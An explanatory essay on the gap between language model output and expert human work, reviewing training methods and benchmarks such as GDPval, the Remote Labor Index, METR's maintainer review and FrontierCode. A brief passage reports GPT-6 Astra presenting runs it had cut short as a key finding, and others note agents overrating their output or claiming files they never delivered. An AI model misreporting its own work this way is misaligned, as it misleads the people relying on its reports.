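# Why Language Model Outputs Fall Short of Expert Human Work, and Which Structural Limits Explain the Gap

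## What the quality gap is and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. People now use the same few models to prove theorems, write software and do jobs that once went to freelancers, and the results vary widely in quality. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified by computer a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In the same year the Center for AI Safety judged in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that a client would not accept an engagement ring that a version of Claude had designed to a freelance brief, because its rounded prongs looked low-effort up close.

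The quality gap is the difference between the work a model produces and the work an experienced professional would produce, or would accept from someone else. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and their results can look contradictory, partly because they have held the work to different standards.

### Four standards of quality

"Expert quality" can mean that the work is better than an average worker's. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, made roughly this kind of comparison after he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business for him. The model planned a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) wrote that the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester. This comparison with students' work doesn't establish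 whether the business would make money, and Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out.

Under a narrower standard, an evaluator compares the model's product with one that a particular professional made for the same brief and decides whether the model's is at least as good. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, works this way, as Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The result depends on which professional was chosen and how much effort they put into the task.

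Quality can also be judged by whether the person who must use the work accepts it, such as the client who will send the ring to a workshop or the engineer who will have to maintain the code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 freelance projects. Evaluators decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the model's deliverable as the commissioned work, but they only stand in for the client, who has money and a deadline at stake. They also compare the deliverable with the freelancer's own, so the test combines acceptance with a comparison against one professional.

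The most demanding standard is excellence, meaning work that the field's leading practitioners would admire. Clients accept plenty of competent, forgettable work, so their acceptance is poor evidence of excellence. Excellent work can also be useless to a client, for example a brilliant drawing when the client needed a plain one by Friday.

The same piece of work can therefore pass by one standard and fail by another. Mollick also had Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months, but he called the first version "accurate and joyless". The second version was a children's game with bells to ring. Even a proof can be entirely correct and very hard to read. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein offers a 265-page draft guide to a proof that fills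 17 million lines of code.

Many tests grade work against a rubric, a list of separate requirements. Rubrics make grading quicker and more consistent, but the scores are easy to misread. Staff at the research group Epoch AI gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard. A model may miss the items that matter most, and rubrics leave out some qualities. Mazeika and colleagues first tried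 a separate rubric for each project, but switched to overall judgments because a design could satisfy the listed items "yet fail professional standards".

Whichever standard applies, a model's best attempt differs from its usual attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Someone who can reliably recognise a success, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, can run the model five times, discard the failures and get a success rate close to 97%. A client who receives a single deliverable, and who hired a professional because they could not judge the details, cares about reliability. Epoch's staff now partly automate one task, making basic charts, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to Fable 5.1 producing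 an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and calculate a penalty for each token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token before seeing it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 1.4 when p is 0.25, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. Over trillions of tokens,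 the network learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and whatever else helps to predict text. Developers filter their collections for quality, but the penalty doesn't measure it, so a clumsy sentence that gets through the filter counts as much as a fine one of the same length.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, called post-training.

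Post-training often begins with example answers. People, or other models, write good replies to a wide range of requests, and developers train the network on those replies with the same penalty as before. Writing good replies is slow and expensive. Preference training relies on a much quicker task, in which a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers commonly use many thousands of these choices to fit a second network, a reward model, which scores any answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers an answer with score a to an answer with score b is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, generally with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and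 train on the choices directly. Both approaches teach the model to produce what raters tend to favour, including what they favour for bad reasons.

Training with a checkable reward does not require a rater. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. This suits problems for which someone can write the test in advance. It is much less obvious how to test the prongs of a ring, so for work of that sort developers use human preferences or another model that grades the work against a rubric. Companies mix these stages in different proportions and publish few details.

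### How a model produces a piece of work

Once developers release a model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The network takes a user's request as tokens and returns probabilities for the next token. Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest tokens. Because sampling is random, the same request can produce a good report on one run and a weak one on the next, so reliability needs to be measured separately from best-case quality. Later tokens depend on all the earlier ones, but a model can still write a correction further on, and current models usually write out extensive working before they give a final answer.

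The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens and can write up to 128,000, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. A million tokens is around 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb, far more than most commissions involve. The model's only other source of information is what training stored in its parameters. A designer may remember what a client disliked last spring, but a model can use that information only if somebody puts it in the window.

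Sampling produces only text, so a model needs other software to make a 3D model or a video. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is its harness (many sources call it a scaffold). The Center for AI Safety ran its freelance tests with two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and added a tool that let the model take screenshots, click and type. Each model had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Because the working agents tended to be "overly optimistic about their own output", the researchers also added a critic, a separate agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and returned its objections, until it had no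 more objections or the budget ran out. They found that the critic improved the results, so a score on such a test depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Structural limits and other causes of poor work

A structural limit is a shortfall that follows from how a model is built or trained, and that more of the same training would not remove. A model that draws poor floor plans only because its training included few of them does not have a structural limit, since more floor plans would help. If the training rewards something other than good floor plans, more of it may change little. A different kind of training could still help, so a structural limit need not be permanent.

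Plenty of bad work has simpler causes, such as an unclear request. Mollick's first prompt for the Auden course asked for something "fun and engaging". When he complained about the result, the model fixed each fault within minutes, though it had not detected any of them by itself. He asks whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted or a weakness of the AI, and answers that "sometimes it is hard to tell". A human designer might have asked him a few questions first, but tests of this kind usually don't allow that. In the three that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model receives one fixed set of instructions and cannot discuss them.

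Missing tools and short time limits are another cause, though they do not seem to be the main one. Brand and Burnham point out that in the early Remote Labor Index runs agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program for engineers, do not run on Linux, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. Some had to produce video with a separate video generator, and that generator's trouble rendering legible text counted against the model being tested. After the organisers installed more software and considerably extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of the projects to the required standard.

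File formats are the most mundane cause of failure and the easiest to separate from the others. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page sorts the failures from the 2025 launch into overlapping groups. Of these failures, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, 45.6% were of poor quality, and 35.7% were incomplete. A file converter or a clearer instruction might fix much of the first group. The incomplete work is harder to attribute to a cause, because a truncated video could come from a weak tool, a tight budget or a model that stopped too soon.

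In principle, one can find a structural limit by improving the request, supplying the tools, fixing the format, and training the model further in the same way, then checking whether the shortfall remains. Outsiders can seldom do the further training, but they can compare successive models. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, and the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from the following autumn, puts that model at 41.3%. Much of what held agents back in 2025 was evidently removable, which is a reason not to declare limits early. But the newer models differ from the older ones in size, data, training methods and harness all at once, so the rise alone cannot show whether it came from more of the same training or from something different in kind. At 41.3%, evaluators would still reject more than half of the projects.

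Researchers have offered four main explanations for the part of the gap that remains after requests and tools improve, and more than one may be true. The first is that training may not aim at excellence as an expert understands it, since pretraining favours typical text, preference training favours what raters choose, and checkable rewards cover only work that a program can test. The second is a lack of grounded verification, which means checking work against something outside the model's own text, such as a proof checker, a running program or a client. Without it, a model may be unable to tell its good drafts from its bad ones. The third is error accumulation. A task is less likely to succeed when it needs more steps that depend on each other, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The fourth is that models do not learn from practice. A jeweller who has had a ring sent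 back makes the next one differently, but a model with fixed parameters starts every task with the same abilities, apart from any notes that the harness has kept.

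## Blind comparisons with professionals' work

Researchers can measure the quality gap directly by giving a professional and a model the same job and asking other experts whose result is better. In a blind comparison, these graders do not know who produced which result. Epoch AI's page about GDPval describes the usual arrangement, in which the grader sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables and ranks them. Hiding the labels guards against bias, since a grader who knew that a machine had written a report might mark it down for that reason or be impressed enough to overlook real faults.

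Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model, and the headline score is usually the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. A score of 50% is therefore a little below parity. Suppose a second, equally skilled professional took the model's place, and graders called 15% of the pairs a tie. That professional would win half of the remaining 85%, or 42.5%, and would score 57.5%.

### GDPval and office work

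*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives. They were drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and have the highest total pay in their sector among occupations that consist mostly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each.

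*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2026), a poster, reproduces one of the tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF manual. Colleagues will use it to book temporary housing for members. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and ran its blind comparisons on those. The graders worked in the relevant occupation and took more than an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the text, and some models' writing was recognisable. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself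 by name.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so individual verdicts are noisy. Random disagreement pulls scores toward the middle, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones.

Patwardhan and colleagues showed further experts a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to professionals' work on GDPval. The most common rating was that the model's work was usable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they rated the model's version better than the professional's, contradicting the original grader.

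The graders also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers sorted the explanations by complaint. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently said they would provide a file but didn't, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All four sometimes invented data or made calculation errors.

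Results also depended on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports from an OpenAI chart that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of between 45% and 50% on spreadsheets, PDFs, slides and other formats, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 reached 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. The Decoder suspects that neat layout, which plain text lacks, swayed the graders. If so, some of the apparent near-parity came from presentation. However, Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so they may be harder for other reasons. A cleaner test would show graders the same content with and without its layout.

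Scores have since risen steeply. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. OpenAI's poster gives roughly the same figure for its top model and describes the comparisons as blind and made by experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does not identify the graders, so the 74% is the latest score that clearly comes from human experts.

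Neither figure is comparable to the scores from GDPval-AA, a separate test that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. In that test, a model (Gemini 3 Pro at the time of Brand and Burnham's review) compares the deliverables of other models with one another. The test includes no human deliverables, so it can rank models but cannot measure how close they come to professionals.

### The Remote Labor Index and whole commissions

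Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index mainly from jobs that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They added projects from other sources, and 240 projects in all passed their checks. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. In one of the longest public examples, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

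Unlike GDPval's comparisons, these are not blind. Evaluators know that the freelancer's deliverable is the reference and that the other came from an AI, so any prejudice about machine work can influence them. They judge whether a reasonable client would reject the model's work, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the freelancer's. Three people evaluate each deliverable and the majority decides.

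Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, which is long enough to spot a corrupt file but perhaps not a subtle flaw in an engineering drawing. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as models submit more complex work.

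In 2025 the failures were usually obvious. Besides the corrupt, incomplete and poor-quality work, 14.8% of the deliverables contained inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketch.

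The few successes came mostly from audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts, and they were cheap jobs. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

By the summer of 2026 some failures had become much harder to see. The client in the engagement-ring project had a ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and narrow with a point at each end. The freelancer had a photograph and a table of specifications to work from, and had to deliver a new 3D model with photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

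Swapping the stone means redesigning its setting. Prongs are the small metal claws that grip a stone, and they need particular care on a marquise because the stone's points chip easily. Fable 5's ring fell short on its prongs, though the Center for AI Safety otherwise found it far better than earlier models' rings. The Center's published summary of the brief doesn't mention prongs, but a jeweller attends to them without being asked.

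Overall scores rose quickly over the same period. The best result went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17% for Opus 4.6. As of July 2026, Scale AI's table listed GPT-5.5 at 6.25%, Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and Fable 5 at 15.8%. The best result had therefore risen from six projects to about 38 out of 240. With so few projects, chance could move a score of 15.8% by four or five points in either direction, but the increase since 2025 is far too large to be luck.

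Some of the increase came from larger budgets and better tools. The organisers allowed each agent $30 per project at launch, but by 2026 they allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and provided a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. They also added the critic agent, which helped agents use larger budgets to produce better work, but the Center published no scores for the same models without it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in the same harness with a critic. Fable 5's larger budget mostly reflected its higher price, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the model.

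The Center also tried to automate the evaluators' job with an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness on four earlier models until its pass rate matched the 3.3% that people had given them. The agent then overrated two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people (2.9 times as many), and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people (2.3 times as many). It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

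One architecture project shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and a measured floor plan. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts, but that was on models from 2025. The Center's experience is a reason to be cautious about any later score, including GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval, until it is clear that people did the grading.

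### Why the two scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests that month, along with APEX-Agents, Mercor's set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them to be hard for models | Past freelance projects |
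| Usual product | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only what the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | A model applies a rubric | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

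The greater length of freelance projects does not seem to explain the gap, because human hours are a poor measure of difficulty across such varied work, though they may work better within one field. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as the tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long freelancers had taken, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, yet finish in minutes some digital art and coding that takes a person hours. APEX-Agents also suggests that length is a poor guide, since it has the shortest tasks and only a middling score. That evidence is weaker because its tasks were selected for difficulty and a model did the grading.

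The type of product explains more. An agent can make a spreadsheet or a report by writing text and code, which is what language models do best. An agent animating an advertisement has to control visual software, watch the result, listen to the soundtrack and judge whether the two fit together. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores partly to the longer projects and partly to a field-wide weakness in work beyond text. Mazeika and colleagues note that software, research and writing dominate earlier tests of agents but are a much smaller share of the freelance market.

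The instructions also matter. Both tests supply everything needed for the job, but a GDPval prompt may also include guidance on where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the answer, so whoever wrote it has already done part of the thinking. The difference in scoring rules probably matters less, because both tests count a result equal in quality to the professional's as a success.

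Both benchmarks leave out parts of professional work, so their scores don't estimate how many jobs a model could take over. GDPval omits tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten know-how or conversations with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require the freelancer to deal with the client during the work. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored almost perfectly, professionals would remain and would spend more of their day delegating work and checking the results. They also point out that GDPval will become more flawed with time. About 5% of its tasks already assume a date that has passed, such as a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

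### Business advice and grant paperwork

Written advice needs no visual software, so testing it helps show whether the gap is confined to pictures and sound. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice using 413 questions that 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote from cases they had worked on. A typical question describes a business problem in a particular European country in about 200 words. Its author also wrote a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. For a German personnel decision, one item might be to consult the works council.

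Six models answered each question from a single prompt, without tools or files. Two experts graded every answer without knowing its source, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric covering areas such as reasoning and local knowledge. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%.

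For 33 of the questions, the author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside the models' answers. The human answers solved 92.4% of these questions, and graders ranked them above every model's answer 74% of the time.

The true gap is probably smaller than the gap between 56.9% and 92.4%, because the person who wrote each human answer had also written the checklist and knew what the graders would look for. The human answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, and Fable 5's answers met 61.9%. On the general rubric, which gave the writers no such advantage, the human answers scored 4.33 and Fable 5's scored 4.14.

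The selection of questions also put the models at a disadvantage. Before Arnal and colleagues accepted a question, they had one model answer it and another mark the answer. The question's writer had to revise the question or the checklist until the answers met no more than 60% of the items, which took about 30 attempts on average. That procedure is likely to fill a checklist with points that models overlook. The graders' preference for the human answers is harder to dismiss, because a ranking does not depend on the checklist in the same way. But graders often disagreed about the order of the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.34 between their rankings, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship.

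A study of grant paperwork found the opposite with much weaker models. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, requires grant applicants to explain how they will store, protect and share their data. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of these plans from real applications with plans written for the same projects by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's open model Llama 3.3. Each of 21 reviewers, many of them university data librarians, read three unlabeled plans, one by a human, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Llama.

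Nineteen of the 21 reviewers were satisfied with the GPT-4.1 plan, nine with the human plan and four with Llama's. They marked 48 errors in the GPT-4.1 plans and 147 in the human ones, mostly for vague language or missing content. Only three recognised that a machine had written the GPT-4.1 plan, while about a third thought a machine had written the human plan. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between GPT-4.1 and the human authors (p = 0.005).

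The human plans in this comparison were not especially strong. Researchers write them as one more requirement of a grant application, and Zeinali and colleagues observe that they often lack training in data sharing. The plan also follows a fixed template, so completeness and clear wording matter a lot. GPT-4.1's prompt included the researchers' own description of their data, copied from the human plan, and the terms of the participants' consent where the project had any. The reviewers could judge whether a plan was clear and met the rules, but they could not check whether the laboratory could carry it out.

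EuroExec compared models with specialists answering questions from their own careers, while the NIH study compared them with scientists doing a tedious task. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. However, the easy format cannot fully explain the NIH result, because Llama worked from the same prompt and template as GPT-4.1 and did no better than the scientists.

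### Losses, causes and feedback

A blind comparison does not show why the model lost. Fable 5 may have given the ring rounded prongs because it lacked a jeweller's knowledge, because it had the knowledge but took a shortcut, or because it never looked at the finished ring closely enough to notice. These causes fit different explanations of the quality gap, but all lead to the same rejection. The graders' written comments don't identify the cause either, because they describe the product and not how the model made it.

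To find causes, researchers have to change one thing and repeat the comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which had left stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. They added general instructions to the prompt, including one to convert every page to an image and inspect it before submitting. The model then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points, so that part of the gap could evidently be removed without further training. But 64% of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%, even though the model had almost always inspected the slides.

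In another experiment, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Many employees would ask their manager, but none of these comparisons allows that. The closest thing to feedback is the critic in the Remote Labor Index, which is also a model and works only from the same brief.

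The lack of feedback also affects estimates of how useful the models are. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if it is not good enough. The average time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and H was 404 minutes, which gives about 360 minutes. The professional would save only about a tenth of the time, although the model works 90 times faster than a person.

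That calculation assumes that the professional discards an unsatisfactory draft and does the work from scratch. Many would instead tell the model what was wrong and let it try again. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that this would probably raise the model's chance of success, but they did not measure by how much. Their estimate also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh the time saved.

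## Reviews by people who would have to use the work

Most graders in a blind comparison judge work that someone else commissioned. They know the occupation but not the client, and they never have to open the file again. But if an engineer who maintains a piece of software accepts a change that is hard to follow, she may have to make sense of it herself a year later, when something breaks.

Reviewers like her know the project and apply their own standards, some of which they may never have written down. They usually judge a piece of work by itself and decide whether it is good enough to use, which is close to the decision an employer makes. The studies tend to be small, though, because each reviewer can judge only work for their own project. It is also often impossible to hide from reviewers that a model did the work.

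Some researchers ask these reviewers to write down their requirements once and then use an automated judge, a model that grades work in place of a person. This lets researchers test each new model without having the reviewers read everything it produces, but the judge, unlike the reviewers, won't have to use the work.

### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software projects already have a formal version of this review. Anyone can propose a change, and a small group of maintainers decides which changes to merge. Most tests of coding agents leave the maintainers out. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, gives an agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source projects, runs tests on the changed code, and gives full credit if the tests pass.

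In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how many of these passing changes a maintainer would merge. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change.

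Maintainers can disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

The models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, or 24 points lower after this adjustment. These numbers imply that, out of 100 problems, the average model solved about 58 according to the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 23 of the solutions, or 34 after the adjustment. METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. This seems fair, because when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems, they found an acceptable change for only one.

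The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing changes did not really work. Claude Opus 4 produced working solutions to many problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, but the code was poor, so the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

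We would expect training with checkable rewards to produce poor code that works, because these rewards do not measure whether a person can read the result. The changes that did not work are simpler to explain, since the tests did not cover everything the fix had to do.

METR does not claim that its result "represents a fundamental capability limitation". Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually read the maintainer's comments and submit an improved version. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the style problems.

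METR deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests, which helped the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison. The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger pieces of work.

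The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates may be growing, but METR considers its evidence for this weak. It found that acceptance rose almost 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference in growth fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### How a maintainer's standards become a grade

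Reviewing hundreds of changes by hand is slow, and someone has to do it again for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to record the maintainers' judgment once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task, much of it on the rubric.

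The maintainer divides the requirements into blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted, and lesser requirements with different weights. A change that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives the weighted share of the requirements it meets. A correct change with clumsy names might score 80%, while a tidy one that makes the program much slower might score zero.

The grade combines several checks. Ordinary tests check whether the program behaves correctly, and a script checks whether the agent changed only the files it needed to. The agent's own tests are also run on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. An automated judge assesses readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

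The maintainers also tested their own rubrics. They played a lazy programmer who wants a passing grade for bad work, and closed any loopholes they found. Then they wrote a good solution with a different design, and loosened the rubric if that solution failed.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. The scores mix zeros with partial credit, so they are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

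One task shows that a change can behave correctly and still score zero. The maintainer of a C++ program wanted a new function for printing warnings, to be used throughout the program. For warnings that ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error, where the function also printed.

A user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge the change. Another maintainer might have merged it and fixed the lines afterwards, so the zero partly reflects one person's strictness. It also reflects a problem that tests run today cannot detect, because it arises only when somebody edits the program again.

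Scores have since risen. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* quotes Anthropic's figure of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest set. Cognition has also released new versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to agents that look up a solution online, and Epoch AI lists version 2.0 as a separate test. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The versions are not comparable, so the difference between 13.4% and 49.1% does not measure how much models improved in those five months.

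### Office work for real and invented employers

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

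The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements but fell short on every task. GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a pilot experiment where it had to evaluate other models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

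Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into one graph that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer who did the same task produced a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues report that the models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to exercise judgment or pick up a pattern from examples.

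Hong and colleagues removed basic charts from the test, a task that Epoch now partly automates. This makes sense in a test meant to track what models still cannot do. But because tasks leave the test once models master them, "every task failed" does not mean that models can do none of Epoch's work.

Much office work also involves finding out what the job requires. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduces a test of this, with 91 tasks spread over four projects that each last several weeks. The models have to work from nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict each other. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks from their own experience of such work, but the employers are invented and a model grades the output, so nobody has to use it.

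In June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the requirements.

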